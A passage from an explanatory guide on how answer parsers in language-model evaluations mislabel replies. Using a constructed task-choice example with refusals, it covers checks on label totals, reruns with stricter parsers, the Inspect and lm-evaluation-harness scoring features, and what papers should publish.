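A parser should also give the same reply the same label every time. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, picks an option at random when its parser finds no answer. In a knowledge test, this gives the model the score it would get by guessing. In the constructed experiment, it would count about half of the refusals as choices of task A and so understate the treatment's effect.

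### Reply styles nobody has stored

None of these tests covers a style of reply that the researchers haven't seen or thought of, and a new model may use one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the text rule failed to find an answer in at most 1.3% of replies from Falcon-3 7B on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. Researchers who had tested it only on that model would have thought it nearly perfect. On the same benchmarks, it failed on 5.2% to 47.4% of replies from Llama-3 3B.

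Counting how many labels each rule produced can give early warning of parsing errors. In *ABCD*, the first rule in the chain, which looks for the requested phrase, handled over 95% of replies from most models but only about 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models. Looser rules handled the remaining replies, so those replies are the ones to read first.

But a reply in a new style can match the strictest rule and still get the wrong label. Suppose a model uses the letters as headings. It writes "A" on the first line, explains beneath it why it won't write a fake review, then writes "B" and sorts the words. A rule that accepts a letter alone on the first line would record a choice of A, and the count of parsing failures wouldn't rise. Researchers should read some replies from each new model before the main experiment and add any new styles to the test set.

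### Checks on totals

Researchers can often detect misread replies from the totals if they count every label separately in each condition. The table shows the counts from the first-mention parser in the running example and from a repaired parser.

| Constructed data | First mention, control | First mention, treatment | Repaired, control | Repaired, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 | 50 | 20 |
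| B | 40 | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| REFUSED | 0 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| BOTH, REDIRECTED or UNCLEAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The measured shares of 0.60 and 0.65 look unremarkable, but the absence of refusals is suspicious, because anyone who had read a few treatment replies would have seen one. A zero for an outcome known to occur is strong evidence of a fault, as it was when a judge's stored verdicts showed 190 CORRECT and no INCORRECT. A zero is weaker evidence when the outcome isn't known to occur, since an outcome with a true rate of 1% would be absent from about 37% of samples of 100 replies.

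A parse failure rate that differs between conditions is another warning sign. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* includes a small test of GPT-5.4-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The share of answers the parser couldn't read was 0% at low effort, 2.5% at medium and 7.6% at high. Scoring unreadable answers as wrong would cap accuracy at 92.4% for high effort, compared with 100% for low effort.

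Faults can also arise after parsing, such as when analysis code assigns trials to the wrong condition or subtracts the treatment share from the control share. Researchers can catch these by replacing the model with a script whose replies have known labels. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for contributors to a public collection of evaluations, recommends doing this with a script that always gives the right answer.

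The script for a task-choice study should also include refusals. The 200 constructed replies would work, because the whole pipeline should give an effect of −0.30 as a share of all trials, or −0.192 if the study drops refusals. A result of +0.30 would suggest that the subtraction is reversed, and a result of +0.05 would suggest that refusals are being counted as choices of task A.

### Rerunning an analysis with a stricter parser

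A further check is to repeat the analysis on the same replies with a different parser, because the choice of parser can change the results substantially. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used three text rules to score one set of Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 school maths problems. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it required a number after a set marker, and 54.6% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs.

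Those figures show that the rules disagree, but not how a disagreement affects a study's conclusions. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* comes closer to showing this. In each debate, three copies of a model answer a multiple-choice question separately and then discuss it for three rounds. The researchers compare the majority answer before and after the discussion. A debate is a collapse if a right majority becomes wrong, and a correction if a wrong majority becomes right. In the other two categories, the majority stays right or stays wrong.

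The parser looks for "Final Answer: X", then for phrases such as "answer is X", then for a letter on its own in the last lines, and finally takes the last valid option letter anywhere in the reply. To test how much the results depended on that final rule, the researchers removed it and recalculated the majorities in 1,620 debates. Without it, the parser could assign a category to only 957 debates (59%), and 55 of those (5.7%) changed category. The changes altered 25 collapse labels and 29 correction labels.

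The researchers say that most of the unlabelled debates were long ones between Qwen models. They think the rerun limits how much the loosest rule could matter where the strict parser still gives a label, but that it doesn't replace checking the full transcripts.

This caution is justified, because the 957 debates are those in which the models mostly followed the format. The other 663 depended on the loosest rule, and the rerun gives no second reading of them. The share of all 1,620 debates that would change category could be anywhere from 3.4%, if a better parser changed none of those 663, to 44%, if it changed all of them.

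A change of category also doesn't show which parser was right. The study drops unreadable answers before taking the majority, and it breaks ties alphabetically. If the strict parser can't read one of three answers, the other two may tie, in which case alphabetical order determines the result.

Even 5.7% could matter for an outcome as rare as collapse, which occurred in 253 of the study's 6,925 main debates (3.7%). In a smaller test on GPQA, the rule for handling missing answers determined the sign of a result. Mistral Small 4 had 21 corrections and 20 collapses, a net gain of one question. Four questions had no valid majority at the start, and leaving them out turned the gain into a net loss of one. A difference of one question in 198 is negligible either way.

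### How evaluation frameworks handle extraction

Many researchers use a shared framework instead of writing their own pipeline. One such framework, Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes it easy to try a second parser. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that one command applies a new scorer to a saved log without generating the replies again. By default, the command adds the new scores and keeps the old ones.

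Inspect also has separate reason codes for a reply in the wrong format, a refusal, an empty reply and a judge's verdict that the program can't read, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. If a text rule finds no answer, Inspect scores the reply as incorrect and records the format code. Inspect leaves refusal detection to the individual scorer, which can then label the reply NOANSWER.

The summary figures can hide these distinctions. Inspect's default averaging converts NOANSWER to zero before it calculates the overall score. If researchers scored a choice of task A as 1, the running example would have scores of 0.50 and 0.20. These are the correct shares of all trials, but the researchers would have to count the labels or reason codes in the individual results to see that refusals rose from 10 to 45.

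The count of missing verdicts also needs checking. Suppose Inspect runs an item twice, and the judge marks one reply correct but gives no readable verdict on the other. With the default averaging, the item scores 1.0 and the summary reports no unscored items.

Some of Inspect's ready-made scorers would misclassify the refusals in the running example. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes one of them, `includes()`, which checks whether a target text appears anywhere in the reply. With "Task A" as the target, it would count "I can't help with Task A" as a match. It is sensible for finding a rare word in an answer, but not for identifying which of two tasks named in the prompt the model chose.

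The other framework, lm-evaluation-harness, can run several parsers on the same replies and report the results of each in a separate row. The example in its *Filters* pairs a strict rule with a flexible one. A large gap between the rows would mean that the result depends on the parser, but the comparison would miss a fault that both rules share.

According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points*, the framework's main Python function saves every reply by default and records which version of the code produced the results. At the command line, researchers have to add `--log_samples` to save the replies. The framework can also run its tests for the chosen tasks before an evaluation begins, but this is off by default.

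For evaluations built on Inspect, the guide from Inspect Evals, which the collection no longer enforces, advises contributors to test their text rules, including edge cases. Inspect Evals' current *Technical Contribution Guide* still requires tests for any non-trivial logic, with scripted model outputs so that the results don't vary. It directs people writing new evaluations to a template whose automatic checks don't include these tests unless the author adds them. A project that starts from the template could therefore change its parser without rerunning it on any stored replies.

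### What a paper should publish

Readers can judge a parser only if they have the material the researchers used. For the running example, a sufficient record could look like this.

| Item | Entry (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Parser | Code for version 2, with the test set and the label definitions |
| Replies | All 200 in full, with the prompt, the model, the condition and the reason generation ended |
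| Labels in the control condition | 50 A, 40 B, 10 REFUSED |
| Labels in the treatment condition | 20 A, 35 B, 45 REFUSED |
| Hand audit | All 200 replies read; 55 errors in version 1, all refusals; none in version 2 |
| Effect on the share choosing task A | −0.30 |
| Effect under a second parser (a judge) | −0.30 |

Results from two versions of a parser may not be comparable. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires a new version number and a changelog entry whenever a change to the scoring logic could affect results. Without these records, a reader who compares an old score with a new one could mistake the effect of a parser fix for an improvement in the model.

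The audit should state how it treated refusals. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does this well. It counts an extraction as correct if the parser returns the option the model chose, or returns a missing value when the model chose none. Its parser was correct on at least 98% of the 100 hand-checked replies per model. The study reports one figure per model, but each sample covers three psychological tests in four versions, or about eight replies per combination, so the audit couldn't show whether one version caused more errors.

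The second parser should work differently from the first, so a text rule and a judge make a better pair than two text rules. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a language model to extract answers and repeats one of its analyses with a different model as the extractor. If the two parsers give effects with different signs, the researchers should read the replies on which they disagree. In the running example, versions 1 and 2 disagree on only 55 replies.

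Researchers can't always publish every reply. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* restricts its full transcripts to people who apply and agree to conditions, because the transcripts contain persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The code, summary tables and a version of the data without transcripts are public. Anyone can recalculate the main counts from these, but rerunning the strict parser requires the restricted text. A task-choice study whose replies include fake reviews or more harmful text could use the same arrangement.
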